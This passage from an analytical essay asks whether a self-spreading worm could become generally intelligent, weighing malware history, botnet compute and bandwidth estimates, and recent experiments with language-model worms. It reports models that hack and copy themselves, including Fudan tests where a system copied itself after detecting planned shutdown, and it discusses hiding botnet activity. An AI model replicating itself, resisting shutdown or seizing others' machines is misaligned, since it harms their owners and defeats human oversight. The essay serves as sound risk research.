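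Slammer infected most of its victims within minutes, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about worms that last longer. Conficker provides much better evidence. It appeared in November 2008, and over the next five months its developers released versions with more ways to spread and receive instructions. The last version, in April 2009, installed other criminals' programs for sending spam and selling fake security software. A coalition of security companies and Internet registries had meanwhile blocked many of the addresses the developers could use to control it.

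No new version followed, but Conficker stayed on more than a million computers for years after its programmers stopped working on it, and nobody reported that it gained any new functions. This is about the closest thing on record to an experiment on the claim. The result may only reflect how faithfully Conficker copied itself, since its programmers had no reason to build in variation. But most worms also copy themselves faithfully, so they face the same obstacle.

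### Where new functions came from

Even the Morris worm used functions that its author had not written. *Crisis and aftermath* (Spafford, 1989) describes how it spread using utilities already in Unix, the operating system of the machines it infected. This satisfies premise 1 in the weak sense that every program can use what the operating system provides. Morris chose which utilities the worm would use and what it would do with them.

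Stuxnet is the most impressive example of a worm acting without supervision. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant for enriching uranium, while the plant's operators saw normal readings. It could do this on computers with no connection to the Internet, where nobody could send it commands. Like Deep Blue, it was extremely good at one task because people had prepared it for that task. Its developers had supplied all of its information about centrifuges beforehand. The security company Symantec estimated that developing Stuxnet might have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting people in supporting roles. Most of the roughly 100,000 computers it infected had no connection to the equipment it was built to attack, and on those it did little except copy itself.

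Flame looks more like a program that grows. It could arrive on a computer as a smaller program and expand to 20 megabytes as it acquired modules, of which Kaspersky counted about 20. Its operators chose and sent the modules, though someone who could see only the infected computer might have concluded that Flame was developing new abilities itself. The operators also controlled whether it copied itself to other machines, and after its discovery they sent a command that deleted it from many of them.

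Mirai had many more authors, because someone published its source code on 30 September 2016 and other criminals soon built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 distinct samples and traced them to 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The versions competed for the same devices, and Mirai shut down rival infections, including other versions of itself. The original botnet dominated in September and early October, until newer ones overtook it.

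Mirai's versions copied themselves, passed on their differences and competed for a limited supply of devices, so they roughly met the three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Competition determined which versions succeeded, but only among designs that programmers had written. In late November 2016, for example, one group added a way of infecting another kind of router, and Mirai's total briefly reached 600,000 devices. Deutsche Telekom, a German telephone company, repaired its customers' routers soon afterwards. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained.

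### The npm worm and its borrowed scanner

The npm worm is a more recent test, and it spread in an environment unusually favourable to accumulation. npm is a public registry from which programmers download packages of ready-made JavaScript code. In September 2025 the worm, called Shai-Hulud, began stealing developers' access keys, publishing them, and using them to add itself to other packages those developers controlled. One infected package had more than two million downloads a week, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site.

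Counts of the infected packages vary. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported at least 187 on 16 September. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* lists 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so CISA's figure may count several versions of the same package.

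The worm did use a substantial function from another program. Recorded Future's *Massive Malicious NPM Package Attack Threatens Software Supply Chains* explains that it downloaded and ran TruffleHog, a legitimate tool that searches files for passwords and access keys. This meets even the stricter version of premise 1, because the worm kept a reliable way to reach the function and passed it on to every copy. But the worm's developers had found TruffleHog, recognised that it would be useful and written the code that handled its results. A worm growing by itself would have to do all of this without human help.

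npm packages are also much easier to reuse than most software. Programmers publish them so that other programs can call their functions, usually with instructions for doing so, and the registry holds millions of them. The worm added its own code to hundreds of packages without taking in the functions it found there. Nobody had built it to look for useful functions, and it didn't start doing so by accident. It also had little time, because GitHub, the company that runs npm, learned of the attack on 14 September and acted quickly. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that it removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known signs of the malware.

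A second version appeared in November. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) lists several new functions, including a wider search for access keys, a way for the attackers to send commands to infected machines, and the ability to destroy data. The program also behaved differently when it detected that it was running on a system that builds software automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 affected packages, with over 20 million combined weekly downloads.

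GitHub attributes the changes between the two versions to an organised adversary who studied defences and revised the program between attacks, though someone who didn't know this history might think the worm had adapted by itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes further npm campaigns in April 2026, one of which reused the worm's name. These attacks show that removing infected packages from the registry does not stop people from writing another worm.

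None of the seven programs in the table is known to have gained a function that its authors or operators had not supplied. Among other malicious programs, the clearest exceptions are the accidental mergers and macro snatching described earlier, but these did not lead to programs with a growing range of useful abilities. The Morris worm and Slammer spread without further human help after release and never gained new functions. Conficker, Flame, Mirai and the npm worm all gained functions while people were still working on their code. Stuxnet needed no help once it was inside its target, but its authors had done an exceptional amount of work beforehand.

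### Four decades of malware source code

Seven famous programs could be unrepresentative. The best broader evidence comes from *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018), which analysed the source code of 456 malware samples from 428 families, the oldest from 1975. A family is a group of programs descended from the same original. The paper extended a 2016 study that used a smaller dataset and did not look at code reuse (Tapiador, 2021).

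Calleja and colleagues measured the size and quality of malicious programs' code and estimated how much work it had taken to write. Both size and estimated effort grew nearly tenfold per decade, or about 26% a year. The code's quality, by the usual measures, was similar to that of harmless software.

The growth in effort is not a separate discovery from the growth in size. The researchers estimated effort with COCOMO, a long-established formula that predicts it mainly from the number of lines of code. Its basic version for small teams is:

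$$E = 2.4 \times L^{1.05}$$

$E$ is the effort in person-months (one person working for a month) and $L$ is the length of the program in thousands of lines. A program of 1,000 lines would take 2.4 person-months, one of 10,000 lines about 27, and one of 100,000 lines about 300. Making a program ten times longer always raises the estimate about elevenfold. The formula also treats every line as newly written, so it overestimates the effort when the author copied large parts of the program.

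Malware writers often copied code. Calleja and colleagues found a significant number of code clones (identical or very similar fragments) in malware from different families. Tapiador gives the example of two programs that shared code for shutting down antivirus software. Slammer's author took much of the worm from a program that someone else had published to demonstrate the flaw.

Malware families also grew from one version to the next. Raymond Roberts of Microsoft told a security conference in 2008 that some malware had become as complex as many decent-sized software projects. He said its producers were adding functions and adopting better development methods to get as much out of it as possible.

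### Growth across many programs

The average length of malicious programs grew tenfold per decade because people wrote new, longer programs, not because existing ones grew. A surviving copy of a 1,000-line virus from 1990 still has 1,000 lines. If it had grown at the average rate, it would have had a million lines by 2020.

A malware family's growth from version to version fits the claim more closely, since the later programs contain much of the earlier ones. But a programmer worked on the code between versions. The April 2009 version of Conficker differed from the November 2008 version because of that work, not because the earlier copies had changed as they ran.

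A defender of the claim could answer that it shouldn't matter who moves the code, because functions still spread from one malware family to another, useful ones survive, and programs become more capable over time. Kraikivski describes much the same pattern in proposing that programs could gain skills by exchanging functions. On this view, malware and its programmers form one evolving system, and the programmers are one source of variation.

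That is a reasonable way to describe the history of malware, and it may help to predict which techniques will spread. But the system it describes already includes general intelligence, because it includes people, who recognise which functions are worth having, connect them to the rest of the program and test the result. Without those people, the system can no longer integrate new functions, as happened with Conficker. For the claim to hold, a program would have to be able to keep gaining functions after its programmers had gone.

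The code reuse in the study is therefore good evidence that malicious functions can work in more than one program, because programmers would not keep copying them otherwise. But since programmers did the copying, the reuse is not evidence that the programs could have done it themselves.

### Harm and intelligence in real cases

The Slammer worm sent out copies of itself so fast that it overloaded networks, much as the Morris worm had overloaded computers. Although Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, the overload disrupted airline flights, cash machines and the terminals that emergency-call staff used in Bellevue, Washington. In South Korea, most broadband customers lost their connections.

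Mirai's operators did intend harm, but the program's part in it was simple. Antonakakis and colleagues identified more than 15,000 attacks in which infected devices flooded a target with traffic. An attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made many popular sites hard to reach. Each camera or router contributed very little, and the damage came from the number of devices and from how many other services relied on the target.

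Flame was far more elaborate than either, but it caused no comparable disruption because its operators wanted to spy unnoticed. The damage a program does is a poor guide to its intelligence, since Slammer did more damage with 376 bytes than Flame did with 20 megabytes.

Greater ability can still make a program more harmful. Stuxnet damaged the Natanz centrifuges while the readings looked normal, which a worm that only flooded networks could not have done. The attack required precise knowledge of the equipment, which Stuxnet's developers had and wrote into the program. Other kinds of harm require very little knowledge. Moore and colleagues thought that Slammer would probably have been far more severe with a malicious payload, and a payload could have erased files without any ability to learn or plan.

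### What researchers could have missed

Researchers can only study the malware they find. Flame had been active for at least two years before anyone identified it, and Stuxnet for at least one. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found. A quiet program that gained functions could also have gone unnoticed, especially if it stayed on a few neglected machines. A program that also grew large and spread widely, as the claim requires, would be harder to miss.

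A more serious limitation of the source-code study is that it could only include code that had become available, for example because someone leaked or published it. There is no reason to expect that code to be typical. Governments, for instance, try hard to keep their espionage programs secret. The study would also be very unlikely to include a worm that had grown by itself, even if one existed, because programmers write source code before release, and any functions the worm gained afterwards would exist only in copies on infected machines. The study is good evidence about how people develop malware, but the absence of self-grown programs from it is almost no evidence that none exist.

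Studies of captured copies are more informative, because new functions would show up there. Even so, finding no case is weak evidence that something is impossible. If researchers examined 1,000 independent programs, each with a 0.3% chance of having gained a useful function on its own, there would still be about a 5% chance that none had. If each program's chance were one in a million, researchers would almost certainly find no case. Captured samples are also not independent, since many come from the same few families.

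The lack of documented useful gains is stronger evidence against a program growing into a general intelligence than against a single gain occurring. To become generally intelligent by accumulating gains, a program would need a very large number of them in one line of descent. If the first useful gain is so rare that nobody has documented one, a line with hundreds should be far rarer, unless the early gains made later ones much easier. Researchers also noticed the accidental mergers and the snatched macros, so they would probably have reported a worm that picked up something more useful.

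Hardly anyone has tried to build a worm that accumulates functions, and this is the biggest gap in the record. Criminals want money and governments want information or sabotage, and both usually find it easier to add a function by hand than to build a program that might find one. The history of malware is therefore fairly strong evidence that worms do not start accumulating functions by accident. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a capable programmer deliberately built a worm to accumulate them, which would still fit the claim as long as nobody designed the worm to be intelligent.

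## The computing power, memory and bandwidth a growing program would need

Premise 4 is that a worm could run long enough, on enough hardware, before someone stopped it. Nobody knows how much computing general intelligence requires. The best available comparison is the computing used to train large language models, the most generally capable programs so far. Researchers measure this computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

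Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculated this from the hardware and the length of the training run, and calls the figure low-precision. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Only outside guesses are available for the leading models of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on LessWrong, suggests about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and *My picture of the present in AI*, on the same forum, gives a similar figure for models of that generation.

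### A million hijacked machines

Suppose a worm controls a million machines and gets 10^12 FLOP a second from each, or 10^18 in total. If coordinating them wastes no computation, the botnet could match the GPT-4 figure in about eight months and the Grok 4 figure in about 16 years. Reaching the figure guessed for Mythos 5 would take about 41 years.

The rate of 10^12 is a rough figure for an ordinary PC. A good gaming graphics card can do tens of times more, while the cameras and routers that Mirai infected would do far less. The table changes one assumption at a time.

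| Assumption | Time to match GPT-4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A million machines at 10^12 FLOP a second | 8 months | 16 years |
| Each machine is 50 times as fast | 5 days | 4 months |
| Coordination wastes half the work | 16 months | 32 years |
| Machines are on for eight hours a day | 2 years | 48 years |
| The worm takes a tenth of each machine's capacity | 7 years | 160 years |
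| The botnet has 100,000 machines | 7 years | 160 years |

The worm could also hijack better hardware. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI companies use, together have the same peak speed as the whole botnet. But these chips are in data centres whose owners pay a lot for them and usually monitor how busy they are.

The table also assumes that the botnet stays the same size. Mirai lost five-sixths of its devices in about three months. A million-machine botnet that shrank at that rate and found no new victims would do only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a fifth of the GPT-4 figure. Conficker lasted for years, so a botnet could last eight months, but the machines that nobody repairs are often old and slow.

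The claim that a worm could grow into a general intelligence doesn't require it to keep up with the latest models. Keeping up would be hard, since the computing behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. More computing also doesn't always make a model much more capable. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

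### Folding@home

Volunteers have already pooled more computing power than the imaginary botnet has. Folding@home runs simulations of how proteins move on their computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the project's peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had combined at the time. At that rate, it would have matched the GPT-4 figure in about 100 days and the Grok 4 figure in six and a half years.

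This makes 10^18 a realistic figure for a large network of ordinary computers. But Folding@home had advantages that a worm would lack. Its volunteers wanted the program on their machines, so it could run openly and nobody tried to delete it. Its work was also easy to divide, because one computer could simulate its share for hours and then send back a fairly small result. Training is harder to divide, because each machine's work affects weights that all the others need.

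### Sending 200 gigabytes

After each batch of training data, an algorithm calculates a small adjustment to every weight. When many machines share the work, they normally combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. For a model of 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 22 hours to send at 20 megabits a second. Over a run of 200,000 batches, uploading would take each machine about 500 years.

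Data centres avoid this problem with very fast connections. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) compares hundreds of gigabits a second inside data centres with hundreds of megabits a second on ordinary Internet links, a thousandfold difference.

Low-communication training deals with slow links by letting machines work alone for longer. The best-known method comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. Every worker, which can be one machine or a cluster, starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for many steps. Only then do the workers exchange the overall changes, average them and begin again from the result. In its simplest form, the update is:

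$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\theta - \theta_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared set of weights at the start of the round, $\theta_r$ is worker $r$'s set at the end, $R$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ controls the size of the update. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new weights are the average of the workers' weights. DiLoCo also carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. With eight workers, it did as well as conventional training while communicating 500 times less, and it tolerated workers leaving and joining.

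Workers can also send less in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits. At the usual 32 bits per number, a full block would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each worker stored what it had left out and added it to later rounds.

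Applied to the model of 100 billion weights, these methods make an enormous difference to the time spent uploading at 20 megabits a second:

| Method | One upload | Uploads in 200,000 steps | Total upload time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All adjustments, after every step | 22 hours | 200,000 | 500 years |
| All changes, every 500 steps | 22 hours | 400 | 1 year |
| Compressed changes, every 30 steps | 18 minutes | 6,667 | 12 weeks |

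The table leaves out downloads. In Lidin and colleagues' system, each participant downloads the changes from all the others, which is manageable with 20 participants but impractical with a million. A botnet would have to average changes within small groups. *SPICE* (2026) tests a method of this kind and finds that, when bandwidth is limited, sending fewer numbers to more neighbours works better than sending more numbers to fewer neighbours.

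Splitting training among separate workers also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one DiLoCo worker to eight is equivalent to dividing the computing power by 1.5, and extrapolates this to a factor of about 6 for 10,000 workers. Extending the same trend to a million workers gives a factor of about 15, so training GPT-4 on the botnet would take ten years instead of eight months. No experiment has used anywhere near a million workers, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower.

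### Fitting the model into memory

An ordinary PC can't hold a model of 100 billion weights in memory, let alone train it. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself and the values used to adjust it. That comes to 1.6 terabytes, which would take 200 machines contributing 8 gigabytes each.

Splitting the model like this reduces the penalty for having many workers, because a million machines would form only 5,000 workers of 200 machines each. By Epoch AI's trend, the penalty falls from about 15 to about 5. But if each machine were online 99% of the time, all 200 would be online together only 13% of the time, so the botnet would need spare machines for every part of the model.

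Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the closest real case. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on machines that anyone could volunteer. They divided the model into seven stages, and each machine held one. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same stage averaged a random 5% of their weights in the background, so none had to stop and wait.

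The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and used about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. 330 machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Volunteers' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training continued throughout, and the result was nearly as good as that of a conventional run. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a group of H100 chips in one place.

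This is strong evidence that unreliable machines can train a language model together. However, each machine had to be more powerful than an ordinary home computer, with at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. Pluralis also ran about 44 machines of its own, and only these handled the first and last stages. A central service decided which volunteers could join and where to put them. A botnet's author could build a similar system, but it would give defenders an obvious target.

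### The largest training runs over the Internet

Lidin and colleagues call the training of Covenant-72B the largest run yet carried out over the Internet by collaborating participants. The model has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a standard rule of thumb, six FLOP per weight per token, training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fortieth of the GPT-4 figure and a thousandth of the Grok 4 figure. On most tests, the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

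Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far beyond any home computer. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. But downloading 20 updates of about 2 gigabytes each at that speed would take more than ten minutes. They may have meant 500 megabytes a second, which would be eight times as fast.

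Epoch AI found that the computing used by projects that train models over the Internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, much faster than at the leading companies. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough hardware. It thinks the communication problem is probably solvable, even for very large models.

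A worm might not have to persuade people to contribute, since it takes machines without asking. But it would still need everything else these projects had, including a design for the model, a training method and carefully prepared data.

### Training a known design and searching for one

The GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures cover training after the developers had settled on a design, and leave out most of the experiments that led to it. Transformer reports that companies use a lot of computing power to find out which training recipes work best before they commit to a long run.

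A worm that nobody had designed to be intelligent would have to find a working design itself. Suppose it could test a design by training a small version with 10^20 FLOP. The million-machine botnet could then test about 300,000 designs a year. If one design in a billion worked, finding one would take about 3,000 years on average. A researcher who could narrow the choice to 1,000 plausible designs could test them all on the same botnet in 28 hours.

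The numbers of designs are invented, but they show why the comparison with GPT-4 makes the claim look much more plausible than it is. Choosing a test for the designs also takes knowledge. Language models learn largely by predicting the next token in text that people wrote, which a computer can score automatically. People had to discover that this exercise produces broad abilities, and nothing would lead a worm selected only for spreading to adopt it.

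### The computing work of evolution

Evolution did find a design for general intelligence without a designer, so some researchers have estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the process. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimate in 2012, and Yampolskiy quotes it at length. They were considering whether engineers could create AI by simulating evolution, and reasoned as follows:

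1. The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, makes 10^24.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
3. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP a second with a very simple model. More detailed models could take ten million times as much, and models that treat groups of neurons together could take a thousandth.
4. Evolution had about a billion years. To fit them into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.

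They concluded that a computer would need to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP a second for a year. Multiplying their figures gives a lower end of about 10^34, so 10^31 would require a neuron model that takes even less computation. At 10^18 FLOP a second, the botnet would take 10 trillion years, about 700 times the age of the universe, to do the computation for even the lower published figure.

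Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. One of her methods for forecasting when AI might transform the economy was to estimate the total computing done by our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Her central figure was about 10^41 FLOP, which would take the botnet about 3 quadrillion years. She gave this method only a tenth of the weight in her forecast because she thought developers would probably need much less computing.

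There are good reasons to think these estimates are too high. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and most of the neurons that Shulman and Bostrom counted belong to insects that were never going to evolve into anything like us. A search aimed at intelligence could skip nearly all of that work. They accepted this and wrote that the argument for evolving AI depends on how much a clever search could reduce the computing needed, perhaps by as much as a factor of 10^30. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected more broadly to Cotra's report in 2021, arguing that the amount of computing biology used is of very little use in estimating what an engineered AI would need, because engineers would use completely different methods.

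Language models support both objections, since developers have produced broad abilities with roughly 10^14 times less computing than Cotra's evolutionary figure. But the developers could use less because they understood what they were trying to build. Their methods don't help a worm that has to find the design by mutation and selection, particularly as random changes break most ordinary code.

The estimates could also be too low. They include the computation needed to simulate animals' brains but not their environment. A worm would not need this extra computation, because its environment is the real Internet, but it would have to wait for events there to happen at their normal speed. A more serious problem is that human intelligence may have been a rare accident, so repeating evolution once might not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom mention the possibility that only one in 10^1000 planets with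 life produces human-level intelligence.

The figure of 10^41 FLOP is not a minimum for a worm, because a worm would not have to start from the first neuron. It could reuse software that people had already written, which would save a huge amount of searching. Nobody knows how much searching would remain, so this doesn't give us a better estimate.

### Staying hidden while using a million computers

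A program that uses a lot of computing is hard to hide. If a worm needed as much memory as Pluralis required of its volunteers, most home computers could not run it, and the rest would have little memory left for their owners. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a machine might have to exchange about 113 megabits a second in the worst case, or 1.2 terabytes over a full day. That is enough for many households to notice or for an Internet provider to ask about.

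If each of a million PCs drew an extra 100 watts, the botnet would use 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a large data centre. Each owner would pay for an extra 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day and might hear the fan running all night.

A worm might still go unnoticed. Criminals already use hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, and some owners don't notice for months. A worm could also run only when nobody was using the computer, or use only a tenth of its capacity. At a tenth of capacity, matching GPT-4 would take about seven years instead of eight months, which would give defenders ten times as long to find the worm.

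Defenders also get many chances to detect a large botnet. Suppose the owner of each infected machine has a one in 100,000 chance each day of noticing something odd and sending the program to a security company. With a million infected machines, the company would receive about ten reports a day. One good sample can be enough to start detecting copies elsewhere, although a worm that disguised each copy would make this harder.

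A very large program could still spread quickly. A worm carrying 200 gigabytes would need 22 hours to copy itself over a 20-megabit-per-second connection, while the 376-byte Slammer worm would need a fraction of a millisecond. But if every copy of the larger worm made another every 22 hours, it could reach a million machines in under three weeks. The larger risk to the worm is that someone would notice the download or find the disk full.

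### Which limits are falling

Bandwidth is becoming less of an obstacle. Compression has improved quickly, and larger models make better use of slow connections. In a system like Agora, doubling the width of the model's layers doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computing within them, so machines spend less of their time waiting for data. Delays between distant machines will remain, since signals can't travel faster than light, but a larger model also gives machines more computing to do during those delays.

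Ordinary computers are also getting faster. Shulman and Bostrom used a rate of tenfold every 6.7 years. If that continued, a million-machine botnet could match the Grok 4 figure in about 19 months by the early 2030s, instead of 16 years. The botnet would probably still be far behind the leading developers, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. But if a worm needed only a fixed amount of computing, that amount would become easier to get.

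Blind search would take much longer to become feasible. To do Cotra's 10^41 FLOP in a year, the botnet would have to become about 3 × 10^15 times as fast, which would take around a century at the same rate of improvement. A better search method could shorten this enormously, but someone would have to supply it or the worm would have to find it. Faster computers may not reduce the risk of detection, because defenders benefit from them too, and a worm that uses more of a machine will always leave less for its owner.

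## Self-spreading programs that carry or call a trained language model

A worm could carry a trained model instead of training one on hijacked computers. Such a worm is the hardest case for anyone who doubts that a self-spreading program could grow into a general intelligence, because a trained model can choose and combine functions, which ordinary malware cannot do. Worms that carry a model now exist in laboratories, and programs that call one over the Internet have appeared in real attacks.

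### A worm that plans its own attacks

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow published a preprint on their experiments with a worm built around an open-weight language model. The model dates from 2025 and fits on one high-end graphics chip. Earlier worms carried a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so repairing those weaknesses stopped them. Guan and colleagues' worm examines each machine, plans a way in, tries it and revises the plan if it fails. When it captures a machine with a suitable chip, it can install the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to the model over the network.

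The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs they started one copy and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm:

- correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses
- gained full control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network
- copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62%

The worm copied itself through about five generations on average, and seven at most. It was far slower than Slammer, taking around five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

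Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the weakness and picked a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. The worm still reached most of the network because its copies kept trying. If each attempt has a 44% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts on the same machine will succeed 82% of the time. Retrying extends a worm's reach without making any copy more capable, and it doesn't help with a problem the model can never solve.

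The conditions were also easy for the worm. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and no security software was running. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-defended network, or survive while defenders were looking for it. They deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

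The researchers had 30 graphics chips for many parallel runs, so in the main runs they ran the model on a shared pool of these chips rather than on stolen computing power. They tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a captured machine and start a copy there, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The worm can therefore supply its own computing power in principle, but the spreading figures don't show how fast it would grow if it had to rely on that power.

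The researchers also wrote a lot of software around the model. This software divided the work into stages, kept notes, and gave the model ready-made tools and advice suited to the situation. Guan and colleagues think small models did badly in earlier tests of hacking ability mainly because they lacked such support. In this study, for example, the model kept making errors when it tried to set up the worm on a new machine by itself. With tools written for the job, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had captured.

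### Models that copy themselves when told to

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested whether models could copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) described two systems built on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, over ten trials the first copied itself 50% of the time and the second 90%.

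In the group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 models ten trials each at copying themselves. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran independently of the original and responded to messages. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the two best succeeded in 70% of trials. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good PC, succeeded in 30%.

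The phrase "no human intervention" in the title refers to the period after each trial began. The researchers told the system to replicate itself and gave it the address and passkey of a service that would provide a second machine, so it did not have to break into anything. Its weights, code and start-up scripts were already in one folder. But the researchers gave it no list of steps and deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so it had to notice what was missing and install it.

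Pan and colleagues call the software around their models generic and not specially designed for dangerous abilities, but the project's website, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, describes it as optimised to get the most ability out of each model. A less carefully prepared system might therefore have done worse. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a LessWrong review of the first Fudan experiment, accepts that the models copied themselves to another file system but asks how much of this ability depended on the supporting software.

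Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system copied itself without being told to. While working on an unrelated task, the system found signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself first. The researchers had set up the situation to test whether it would do this. Müller and colleagues cited such cases against Boudry. The cases are relevant to how spreading might start, but not to whether a program becomes more intelligent by spreading.

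In a later test by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, the models had to break into the target machine as well. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports a success rate of 81% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both copied the open weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, rather than their own, which their developers keep private. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself in 33% of attempts, and successful copies could make more. As in Toronto, the researchers chose target machines with known kinds of weakness.

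RepliBench, a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks replication into parts and tests each one. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, copying them to a new machine, and staying there for a long time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed it, found that five leading models could do many of the parts but did not yet pose a credible threat. The tests run in a closed environment, mostly with simulated payment and cloud services. AISI explains that a model probably has to be able to do all the tasks to replicate by itself, but even then it might fail to put them together.

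In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining computing power and money, but AISI found that they struggled to copy themselves to new machines and keep their access. *SOCK* (2025), a University of Arizona benchmark that also requires copies to persist, found significant obstacles too, including difficulty retaining information over a long task.

Some of these results are now out of date, because models in the 2026 Toronto and Palisade experiments copied programs and weights to new machines fairly often. The experiments provide much less evidence about persistence. The Toronto worm ran for a week on a network where nobody tried to remove it, whereas a worm that grew into something intelligent would have to survive for far longer while people tried to remove it.

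### Malware that asks a model for help

In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described several malicious programs that called a language model while running. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, so it was the closest of the group to a self-spreading program. But its developers had not finished it. They had switched off part of the self-rewriting function, and Google found no sign that it could break into a victim's network.

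Another, PROMPTSTEAL, was already in use. Google attributed it to a Russian state-backed group that used it against Ukraine. It queried a Qwen model on an outside service for commands to collect information from a victim's computer.

Neither program was accumulating functions. PROMPTFLUX was meant to change its code to avoid detection, as polymorphic viruses have done for decades, though a language model can vary code much more freely than their fixed methods could. PROMPTSTEAL could carry fewer commands because it could get them from a language model when needed. The parasites in Tierra similarly became shorter because they could use their hosts' copying code instead of carrying their own.

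Both programs also relied on a model that somebody else controlled. Google disabled accounts connected with PROMPTFLUX, and any company that runs a model can do the same. The Toronto worm doesn't have this weakness, because it can run its own copy of the model.

### What grew in the Toronto worm

A worm with a language model could grow by making more copies of itself, storing more notes, adding tools, or changing the model's weights. The table shows what happened to each in a typical Toronto run.

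| | At the start | After seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | About 21 |
| Notes | Nothing about the network | Records of machines, failed attempts and passwords, some of them shared between copies |
| Tools | The researchers' set | The same set, plus programs written for particular targets and occasional changes to the worm's own code |
| Weights | Those of the published model | The same |

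The notes let one copy log in to a machine with a password that another copy had just found elsewhere, so the worm as a whole had more information at the end than at the beginning. Slammer and Conficker did not accumulate information in this way. But most of the notes were facts about one network. A list of passwords for 33 machines would be worthless on a different network, though a record of which techniques tend to fail on which kinds of machine might be useful there.

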